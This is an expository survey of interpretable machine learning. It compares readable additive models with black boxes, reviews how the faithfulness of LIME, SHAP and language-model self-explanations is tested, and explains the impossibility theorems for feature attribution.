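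Caruana and colleagues trained their model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. The average risk of death was about 10%, or log-odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the log-odds, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. For a patient with both who is otherwise average, the total is −0.85, a risk of about 30%.

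This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the pattern was visible in its graph. An expert could set the asthma term to zero or redraw its graph, and every prediction would change accordingly. The graphs also showed two patterns that the 1990s project had missed, lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Perhaps these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care.

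A post-hoc explanation of the neural network might also have revealed the asthma pattern, but a developer could not have corrected the network by editing the explanation. Reading the additive model still required medical knowledge, because the graph showed the lower risk but not the intensive care that explained it. Deleting the asthma term may also leave part of the effect, since related features such as wheezing have their own terms.

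### How much accuracy readable models give up

Caruana and colleagues compared their models with others on pneumonia and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUC:

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
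| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models lost almost no accuracy. The table has no neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with GA2M. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, far too many to read in full, so Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. This looks much like a SHAP explanation, except that the numbers are the model's actual terms and not estimates made from outside the model.

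In a much broader comparison, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model with pair terms on 300 tabular datasets. Without tuning for individual datasets, the model ranked 11th of 29 at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at classification. The paper also tested it on whole regions removed from the training data, using 22 datasets with numerical outcomes. Its R-squared fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method, on 18 of them. The average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than 60% of the total, and the median was 0.12.

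These results may overstate what a readable model can do. Dimitriadis and colleagues' model has terms for every pair of features, so with the 46 pneumonia features it would have 1,035 pairs to inspect instead of 10. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves in many current additive models are too irregular for experts to check. Koike limits each pair term to a simple smooth hill and reports that, on six datasets, the resulting model is comparable in accuracy to standard additive models and close to models with unrestricted pair terms.

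Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons on real tabular data. They found that choosing an additive model often reduces accuracy only a little, and that additive models are most competitive on smaller datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that the loss grows when the outcome depends on many features acting together, because terms for single features and pairs of features can't represent those effects. Simple models can also perform worse because they are less flexible. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network built to be interpretable outperformed simpler interpretable models on nearly all of the datasets tested.

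Rudin's claim therefore holds up well for tabular data, though not for every dataset. None of these comparisons supports it for text or images.

### Testing a classifier as medicine tests drugs

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations but propose a different remedy. Their main example is a heatmap of a chest X-ray. It may highlight part of the lung, but a doctor can't tell whether the classifier responded to signs of disease, the edge of the heart or a texture produced by the scanner. People tend to assume it used the same feature they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues call this the interpretability gap, and they find the same problem in LIME and SHAP. An explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is right, and researchers rarely measure how often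 that happens.

Ghassemi and colleagues would judge classifiers the way doctors judge drugs. Scientists only partly understand how acetaminophen relieves pain, but doctors trust it because randomized trials have shown that it is safe and effective. For a classifier, the researchers want validation in many populations, including patients at other hospitals, and evidence that it improves health without harming disadvantaged groups. They would keep explanations as tools for developers, auditors and regulators, but not as a way for doctors to judge single predictions.

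One of their examples also counts against Rudin's view. In a racially biased healthcare system, even a complete understanding of the algorithm did not reveal the bias, because the developers had set the system the wrong problem. Researchers found the bias by analysing inputs, predictions and outcomes across many patients.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that testing versus explanation is a false choice, since thorough testing should happen anyway. They argue that the X-ray example doesn't apply to medical records. A pixel means nothing by itself, but a doctor who sees that a prediction was based on blood glucose can consider whether that makes sense. They also point out that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. Explanations could help researchers reject implausible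 models before a trial.

Cinà and colleagues are right that the two are compatible, and one of their opponents concedes the point about trials. In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a 2022 thesis that includes the 2021 article, Oakden-Rayner considers it unrealistic to expect clinical evaluation of AI systems on the scale needed. Cheaper tests before deployment can mislead. In the 1990s and 2000s, US clinics widely adopted software that marked possible cancers on mammograms. The software had done well in early tests, but in practice it did not benefit patients and may have harmed some.

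### Testing subgroups and behaviours

Developers can make ordinary testing more informative by dividing each class into subgroups. In the invented test set, the classifier correctly labelled 450 of the 500 positive reviews, a recall of 90%. Suppose 50 of the 500 praise the film with a phrase like "not bad", and the classifier gets only 20 of these right. Its recall is then 40% on those reviews and 95.6% on the rest.

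Results from small subgroups can mislead by chance, just as results from small groups of explanations can. Five yes-or-no traits would divide the 500 positive reviews into 32 groups averaging about 16 reviews, too few for reliable figures.

Developers can avoid the shortage by writing their own test cases. In 2020, LIME's three creators and Tongshuang Wu published a method for this called CheckList, in a paper also titled *Beyond Accuracy*. Users list the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or typos, and write up to three kinds of test for each. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one city's name with another. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction one way, or at least not the other. Users can turn one idea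 into hundreds of cases by swapping words in a template.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial systems from 2019 and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, on whether a text was positive, negative or neutral. The table shows the percentage of test cases that each one failed:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
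| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Changing a place name should not change the prediction | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Adding a negative phrase should not make the prediction more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

BERT was 92.7% accurate on its standard test set, yet it failed most of the tests with negation at the end. These failures prove that the problem exists, but because the test sentences are artificial, the failure rate doesn't measure how often real users meet it. Unlike LIME, CheckList needs no surrogate or proximity kernel, because users compare each prediction directly with what they expected.

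In a user study, people using CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found nearly three times as many faults as people without it. The study did not compare CheckList with explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues do not propose it as a replacement for them. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) has since adapted CheckList's methods for large language models.

Tests can find only the failures that someone thought to look for, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that their list of abilities is incomplete. In the pneumonia case, a model that gave asthma patients a low risk would have looked accurate for that subgroup on the old records, because those patients had survived more often. A directional test would have caught the fault by adding asthma to a patient's record and checking that the predicted risk did not fall. But a developer would have had to think of asthma first, whereas someone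 looking through the additive model's graphs could find the pattern without suspecting it beforehand.

### What each side would accept as proof

A high-stakes problem that only a black box can solve could in principle refute Rudin's position. Rudin had not encountered one by 2018, after working in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) puts the burden on developers, who should always try to build a readable model as accurate as the black box. But a failed search doesn't prove that no such model exists. Rudin makes this point against the statistician Leo Breiman, who judged decision trees to be mediocre predictors from the results of one early method. Rudin doesn't specify how large an accuracy gap, or how long a search, would justify a black box.

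Ghassemi and colleagues take proof to mean reliable performance in experiments, ideally with better outcomes for patients. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* similarly calls for validation and for studies of how a model affects decisions that doctors and patients make together. Cinà and colleagues also accept validation as the standard of effectiveness, but claim that explanations add something to it. That claim needs separate evidence, such as a count of the faulty models that people caught by using explanations before a trial, and they provide none.

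The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* describes an experiment that bears on this dispute, in which researchers would give people the same predictions with and without explanations and measure how often they caught errors and how long they took. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters in medicine if it prevents models from working on new patients or leads doctors to use them badly. Rudin might not be satisfied even if explanations improved decisions on average, because a doctor or judge still couldn't tell which explanations were wrong.

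## Do explanations match what the classifier computes?

Researchers can't directly observe the true reasons for a large neural network's prediction, so they test faithfulness indirectly. Some apply an explanation method to a model whose workings they already know. Others alter the input or the model and check whether the output, or the explanation, changes as it should. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another, so calling a method "faithful" means little unless researchers name the test they used.

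### Why close imitation is not enough

Local fidelity is the easiest measure to obtain, because LIME can compute it while fitting the surrogate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) stresses the need to know it, since LIME's explanation describes the surrogate, which may differ from the classifier.

A surrogate can match the classifier's outputs while using the wrong features. Suppose a classifier of film reviews relies only on the word "wonderful", and every perturbation of a review either keeps both "wonderful" and "Blu-ray" or deletes both. A surrogate that uses only "Blu-ray" would then imitate the classifier perfectly. LIME prevents this error in text by deleting words separately. But perturbations copied from real records keep features together, and in Burger's tests, surrogates that fitted almost equally well sometimes had different top features.

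A surrogate can also fit well because the classifier's output barely varies. If the classifier gives every perturbation a probability between 0.98 and 0.99, a surrogate that always outputs 0.985 is never off by more than 0.005, even though it uses no features.

### Models with a known answer

The original LIME paper tested faithfulness on classifiers that people can read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regression models and decision trees on 1,600 book reviews and, separately, on 1,600 DVD reviews. They limited each classifier to at most 10 words for any one review and treated those words as the correct explanation. For 400 test reviews, they then measured the share of those words that each method included in an explanation of up to 10 words. LIME found over 90% of them for both kinds of classifier on both datasets. A rival method that removes one word at a time did much worse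 on decision trees, where removing a single word often leaves the prediction unchanged.

This was useful evidence in 2016, but the test is lenient. It doesn't measure the size, sign or order of the coefficients. If a classifier used only four words for a review, LIME could fill the other six places in its explanation with irrelevant words without lowering its score. Ribeiro and colleagues also tuned LIME's settings and used 15,000 perturbations per review, three times the software's default for text. Finally, a model that uses ten words can be understood without an explanation method, and LIME's success on such models does not show that it works on a network in which thousands of features interact.

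Planted features extend the idea to models that people cannot read. Researchers add an artificial feature that predicts the label, train a classifier and check whether the explanations include it. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten such features to their reviews. In the training and validation data, each appeared in 10% of reviews in one class and 20% in the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They trained random forests until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. A simulated user then read some explanations from each forest, distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer suspect predictions. It picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the word-removal method. This experiment did not test whether real people notice planted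 features.

This test can wrongly fail a faithful explanation, which would leave out the feature researchers planted in the data if the classifier doesn't use it. Researchers therefore have to check directly whether the classifier depends on the feature, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by pasting the copyright mark onto a photograph of a car.

The same problem affects a recent benchmark for tabular data. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) invented three classification tasks, each with 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, each class's score is a weighted sum of the same five features. In the nonlinear task, the scores combine five features through squares, sines and products. The interaction task uses six features, mostly multiplied in pairs. The remaining features are random noise. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and compared explanations with an answer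 key derived from the formulas. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, uses the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature.

| | Linear | Nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the key: LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Share of attribution on noise features: LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
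| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |

In the interaction task, a method that gave all 20 features equal weight would put 70% of the total on noise features. LIME's 63% is not much better. The theory of LIME predicts the decline from left to right, since a linear surrogate has no terms for products of features.

The exact figures are harder to interpret, because the key describes the formula that produced the labels rather than the network's computation. Katakam excluded misclassified cases because the network may have used other features there, but it may have done so in the remaining cases too. In the two harder tasks, the networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random errors, but only about 85% on new cases. A network that has memorized errors probably responds to some of the noise features, and a faithful explanation would have to give them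 some weight. The key also consists of gradients multiplied by feature values, which is close to how AGOP-IxG works. LIME also used only 1,000 perturbations per case, a fifth of its default for tabular data.

### Deleting and inserting features

Tests that need no answer key rely on a simple idea. If an explanation names the features that matter, deleting them should change the output a lot, and deleting everything else should change it little. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the standard definitions. For a classifier that gives the predicted class the probability s(x), and an explanation that names a set of features R:

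comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count as faithful. The two can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Suppose the toy classifier for film reviews also responds to "superb", and a review contains "superb", "not" and "bad". The classifier gives the review 0.9. It also gives 0.9 to "superb" alone, and 0.3 to "superb" and "bad" without "not". Its other outputs are as before. Two one-word explanations then compare as follows:

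| Explanation | Probability after deleting the word | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only that word | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

"Superb" is the better explanation by sufficiency, and "not" is the better one by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because "superb" is enough for a high probability and "not" keeps "bad" from lowering it.

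Many researchers delete features one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and average the falls in the output. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve. Others start with no features and insert them in the same order, which should raise the output quickly. Both methods avoid choosing an arbitrary number of features, but backup features can still distort the results. If either "wonderful" or "superb" is enough for a positive label, deleting or inserting one may have little effect while the other is present.

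A more basic problem is that deletion can create inputs unlike the training data. Deleting "bad" from "the film is not bad" leaves "the film is not", and the classifier's output for that fragment may reflect how it handles broken sentences more than how it handled the original. In tabular data, researchers often replace a deleted value with the column's average. When a category such as marital status is split across several yes-or-no columns, the averages can describe someone who is 0.4 married and 0.3 divorced.

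El Kacemi and colleagues measured sufficiency for a court-case classifier by keeping the top-ranked 1%, 5% or 10% of tokens (words or parts of words) and replacing the rest with a mask symbol. For an input of 512 tokens, this keeps about 5, 26 or 51. The average change in probability was 0.129, 0.128 and 0.128, so keeping ten times as many tokens brought the output hardly any closer to the original. One possible reason is that the classifier responds mainly to the masks when they fill at least 90% of the document. Another is that the explanations were poor, since they came from Kernel SHAP with 128 perturbations, far too few to determine separate values for 512 tokens.

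El Kacemi and colleagues also trained a version of the classifier with an extra penalty meant to reduce bias. Its sufficiency was worse at every level, rising to 0.180 with 10% of the tokens kept, although its accuracy was about the same. This could mean that SHAP explains the second classifier less faithfully, or equally that the classifier reacts more strongly to masks. The researchers leave the question to tests that use no masking.

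Deletion tests can be unfair between methods as well as between models. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), the same test can remove different amounts of information for methods whose scores are distributed differently, which may unfairly penalize some of them. The paper proposes a correction for the expected information loss.

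Researchers can also misread fidelity scores. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the relative change in the model's output when the top-ranked features are replaced, so a high score means that replacing the "important" features changed little. For one boosted-tree model, the score stayed at about 0.62 whether they replaced the top 3 features or the top 82. Replacing three features therefore changed the output by about 38%, and replacing 79 more changed it no further. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence, but it would also happen if the model depended on only those three features. For the neural network, replacing LIME's top three features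 changed the output by under 2%, while replacing SHAP's changed it by 16%. The paper treats LIME's higher score as better, but the larger change for SHAP suggests that it better identified the features the model uses.

### Retraining the model or scrambling it

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to address the problem of unnatural inputs. Researchers delete the top-ranked features from both the training and the test data, train a new classifier and measure how far accuracy falls. Because features are deleted from both sets, the test inputs resemble the data the new classifier was trained on.

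However, retraining means that the test examines a different classifier. Suppose the first classifier used only the word "wonderful". If a developer deletes that word from all the invented film reviews and retrains, the new classifier can use "Blu-ray" instead and be just as accurate. The developer would then wrongly conclude that "wonderful" did not matter to the first classifier.

Katakam applied ROAR to two real datasets, one on income with 104 features and one on credit card default with 23, and removed up to half of the features. On the income data, the average accuracy, calculated from the area under the accuracy curve, was between 78.8% and 80.1% for all five explanation methods, compared with 81.5% for the full model. On the credit data, it was between 74.9% and 76.7%, compared with 77.4%. With losses this small, the test could barely separate good rankings from bad ones. LIME, which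 did worst on two of the invented tasks, had the best score on the credit data, and AGOP-IxG came last on the income data. ROAR also ranks features by their average attribution over many cases, so it can't show whether any single explanation is right.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced another approach, in which researchers replace the model's trained weights with random ones and explain the same input again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. In a related version, they train a model on shuffled labels and compare its explanations with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

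These checks can expose a bad method, but passing them proves little. A program that assigned importance at random would pass, because its explanations would change every time. The checks are also easy for LIME and Kernel SHAP to pass, because both use only the model's outputs, and scrambling the weights changes almost all of those outputs. The checks are more informative for heatmap methods that use the network's internals, which could end up mostly tracing the outlines in the picture.

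### Results on real tables

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent comparison, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They trained logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on each of 32 datasets and explained a few predictions per class with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and scores that feature by the change in the output. Their main measure of faithfulness, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares each feature's attribution with the change in the output when that feature is perturbed.

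The models were grouped by how well they predicted. For cases that all three models classified correctly, LIME's average score ranged from −0.08 to 0.28 across the groups, Kernel SHAP's from 0.28 to 0.57 and feature ablation's from 0.81 to 0.94. LIME's explanations were generally the most stable when the input changed slightly, so stability did not indicate faithfulness here.

Pereira and colleagues recognize that feature ablation did well partly because it uses nearly the same procedure as the measure. LIME's poor scores may partly reflect the settings they chose, a kernel width of 0.1 and only 200 perturbations, for datasets with 93 features on average and up to 1,776. With such a narrow kernel, very few perturbations may have had much weight, too few to fit dozens of coefficients. The methods scored almost the same on a second measure, based on deleting features in ranked order. In one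 typical group, the averages were 0.495 for LIME, 0.500 for Kernel SHAP and 0.488 for feature ablation.

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) defined relations that should hold between a model's outputs and its explanations, then counted violations. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for Californian house prices and 27 for red wine quality. They then shifted each feature by a fixed amount and recorded how much the prediction changed.

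| | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between attribution and movement | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Cases where the top feature failed to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| "Irrelevant" features that still had an effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Cases where the ratio of the top two attributions was wrong | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

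Random attributions would have a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods reflect something about how the models work. Their rankings are much better for houses than for wine, where eleven related chemical measurements are harder to tell apart. The sizes of the attributions are unreliable on both datasets. Both tasks involve predicting a number, so the results may not apply exactly to classifiers.

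Some of these violations arise because SHAP and the test measure different things, not because the explanation is mistaken. SHAP measures how far a feature's current value moves the prediction from the baseline. In a linear model with independent features, a house of exactly average age would therefore get a SHAP value of zero for age, even if adding ten years would sharply change its predicted price. Spieker and colleagues would count that as a violation because their test measures how sensitive the model is to such a change.

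### Whether the tests agree with one another

Tomsett and colleagues compared several popular faithfulness metrics and found that they correlated only weakly. Sarpong and Commey report that the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another. They recommend using several different metrics and publishing the disagreements.

A single metric can even disagree with itself. Explanation infidelity measures how well the attributions predict changes in the output. Researchers perturb the input, add up the attributions of the deleted features, and take the average squared difference between that sum and the actual fall in the output. The toy review "not bad" has three possible deletions:

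| Deleted | Actual fall in probability | Fall predicted by LIME (0.70, 0.40) | Fall predicted by Shapley values (0.30, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| "bad" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

If the test deletes only one word at a time, LIME has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.16. If all three deletions are equally common, LIME has 0.21 and the Shapley values have 0.11. The better explanation therefore depends on the perturbations the researcher chooses.

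Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. They rewrote eight published metrics in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs that the researcher compares with the original, the rule for scoring each comparison, and the way of combining the scores. All eight check something about the model's outputs, but some check whether attributions predict the size of a change, others whether the output depends on the named features, and others whether those features are enough to support it. Calling an explanation "faithful" therefore doesn't tell the reader which of these properties it has. This account is convincing for metrics such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which clearly measure different things. But a researcher can still carry out a test badly, for example by masking so much of the text that the output no longer reflects the original document.

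Ratings by language models don't solve the problem. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including how closely they reflected the classifier's "real reasoning". The prompt contained the explanation and described the task, the type of classifier and the explanation method. For single cases, it also gave the prediction and some feature values. GPT-5.4 could not run the classifier on other inputs, so it could not check whether the explanation was true.

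The results are what one would expect from a rater in that position. For SHAP and LIME, the faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with a deletion test but 0.75 with the stability of the feature ranking. The second correlation may be partly due to SHAP being both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. The choice of explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, which suggests that GPT-5.4 was largely rating what it knew about each method. The ratings also changed slightly when the prompt told GPT-5.4 to answer as a manager or a developer, although faithfulness can't depend on who is reading. Across all the qualities, its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with those of human participants, so such ratings are a reasonable way to estimate plausibility, which is a different property from faithfulness.

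### Reasons that language models state themselves

A developer can now get a classifier by describing the task to a language model and asking for a label. The model will also generate reasons for the label if prompted, but these are more generated text, so they need testing like any other explanation.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared stated reasons with perturbation-based explanations. The task was to decide whether two records, such as listings for a Nikon D850 camera and a Nikon D750, describe the same thing. They asked three language models, across ten datasets, for a label, a score for each feature and an edited pair of records that would reverse the label. They judged the scores by masking features and measuring how much the model's performance fell. The stated reasons were only weakly faithful, often changed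 with the wording of the prompt, and fitted poorly with the model's suggested edits. When asked how they had arrived at the scores, different models described largely inconsistent procedures.

The perturbation methods did significantly better. One of them, also called LEMON but unrelated to the method of Collaris and colleagues, adapts LIME to pairs of records. Another, CERTA, copies in values from a record that the model labels differently until the label flips, then scores each feature by how often its value was among those changed when the label flipped. But masking tests favour methods that alter the input, which is also why feature ablation did well in Pereira and colleagues' comparison. The perturbation methods also need a lot of computation, because every altered input requires another run of the language model. Teofili and colleagues therefore propose using the stated reasons to decide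 which features to alter first, and report explanations of similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) found little agreement between the reasons language models gave and their SHAP values. They had four small language models from 2024 predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables. They also asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, neutral or negative effect, and compared the answer with the direction of the feature's SHAP values over 250 cases. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and the prompt. Guessing would give 33%. They think the models relied on what a feature's name suggests, as with "profit" or "liabilities".

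This is weak evidence about explanations of single predictions. The models answered a general question about each feature without seeing a particular case. Most of them were also poor classifiers, with average AUCs between 0.53 and 0.64. Agreement with SHAP shows faithfulness only if the SHAP values are faithful, and these came from a small number of samples.

Asking the model to change its own prediction avoids relying on another explanation method. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse its own label, and then classified the edited version. Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Telling a model to identify the key evidence before editing made its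 explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they reversed the label less often.

A successful edit shows that the edited words can change the label, but not that the model knows how it works. Changing "wonderful" to "awful" would reverse the label of almost any film-review classifier, so a larger model may succeed simply because it understands the task better. Having models edit texts for each other would help to separate self-knowledge from understanding of the task.

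The best evidence in favour of language models' stated reasons comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested whether a model's reasons help other language models predict what it will do. The reasons raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The benefit grew with model size in one family, but proprietary models showed no clear trend. The stated reasons therefore contain some information about the model's behaviour.

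*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that deletion tests do not suit stated reasons, partly because asking for an explanation can itself reduce a model's accuracy, so the prompt changes the behaviour under study. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) instead applies a LIME-based method to both the model's answer and its explanation, and compares which input words influenced each. If LIME's estimates are accurate, this shows whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same words. Even if they do, the explanation could still describe the effect of those words wrongly.

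### What test would settle the question

No single test can settle whether explanations are faithful in general, because people draw different conclusions from the same explanation. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of US lenders, who must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by using Shapley values to divide up the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, then naming the factors with the largest shares. Such a notice might accurately describe what separates the two applicants, but one purpose of the law is to help people improve their applications. If two faults are each enough for refusal, they can get equal shares, and an applicant who corrects only one will still be refused. Testing the notice for that purpose means correcting the named faults and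 running the model again.

In a decisive test, researchers would therefore state what change in the output the explanation predicts before running the classifier on the changed input. LIME's explanation of "not bad" would pass such a test for deleting either word alone but fail it for deleting both. Theorems also limit how far any attribution can be relied on for such predictions.

The changed inputs should be realistic, such as reviews that people have rewritten or real records that differ in only a few features, and the explanation method should not have used them already. The comparison should include random attributions and simple feature ablation, since a complicated method that can't beat them adds nothing. It should also include some hand-built models with known interactions and backup features, so that the answer key describes the model and not just the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) already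 applies unit tests, small checks of one behaviour at a time, to attribution methods. The benchmarks by Katakam, Pereira and colleagues, and Spieker and colleagues each meet some of these conditions, but none meets all.

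## Can feature attributions answer what-if questions?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for SHAP and some related methods, using attributions to answer what-if questions about a model can be no better than guessing. Many people use attributions this way. For example, a loan applicant who sees a large negative score beside "income" will probably conclude that a higher income would help.

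### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the scores for each model. Both are Shapley axioms, so the theorem covers SHAP with marginal sampling. It also covers Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up each feature's effect along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

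Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. The reader must use the attributions alone to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the input, such as "Would raising this feature raise the output?" Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the correct answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when the correct answer is no. Both are worst-case figures, meaning the lowest probability for any model in the class.

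Always answering yes gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, while tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 for any guessing strategy that ignores the explanation, and the theorem shows that no way of interpreting complete and linear attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

This result assumes that the question concerns the model's behaviour near the input and that some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave one way near the input and another elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet.

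### Two models with the same attribution

A one-feature model shows why the theorem holds. Let f(x) = x² − x, let the input be x = 1, and let the baseline be +0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The output at the input is 0 and the average output over the baseline is 0.64, so completeness requires an attribution of −0.64. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so raising x raises the output.

A second model is made of two straight pieces. Its output falls from 1.08 at x = −0.8 to 0.20 at x = 0.8, then falls more steeply, passing through 0 at x = 1.

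| | x² − x | Two straight pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = −0.8 | 1.44 | 1.08 |
| Output at x = 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Average over the baseline | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Output at the input, x = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution of x | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | 0.11 | −0.10 |

Both models have the same prediction and attribution, so a reader has to answer the same way for both. If the reader says "raising x raises the output" with probability p, the answer is right for the first model with probability p and for the second with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to 1, just as they would if the reader guessed.

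The general proof works the same way. You can fix any behaviour near the input, then raise or lower the model's output elsewhere until the baseline average produces the attribution you want. For a model with many features, you can do this separately for each feature's curve and add the curves, so that every feature gets the attribution you chose.

The attribution of −0.64 is correct as a comparison with the baseline. It only becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict the effect of a small change.

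*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also has a proposition about how often this happens. For random degree-n polynomials like the one above, the signs of the attribution and the slope disagree at least a quarter of the time, provided that the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. The proof in the appendix also needs the baseline values to average zero, a condition missing from the proposition.

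That condition makes a large difference. For models of the form ax² + bx, with a and b drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the signs disagree 28.5% of the time when the baseline is ±0.8, which averages zero. When the baseline is fixed at 0.8, the average of x² is still 0.64, but the signs disagree only 1.4% of the time, because 0.8 is close to the input and the output usually moves in the direction of the slope over such a short distance. The figure of a quarter therefore doesn't apply to baselines in general.

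### LIME, gradients and the experiments

The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients need not add up to the difference from a baseline, as in the toy review "not bad". It also does not cover plain gradients, which are the model's slopes at the input, or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. A gradient correctly answers the question about x² − x, at least for small changes.

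A method that an impossibility theorem doesn't cover may still be unreliable, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and explained 20 examples. One test concerned recourse, meaning whether changing a feature would move the output in the desired direction. The other concerned spurious features, meaning whether the network responded to a given feature at all.

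On simple tabular data, LIME and gradients could beat SHAP. On images, all the methods performed near chance, including those the theorem doesn't cover. The experiments used a simplified LIME that fitted a penalized linear regression to the raw features. By default, the LIME software first divides each feature into ranges, so its results on tabular data could well be different.

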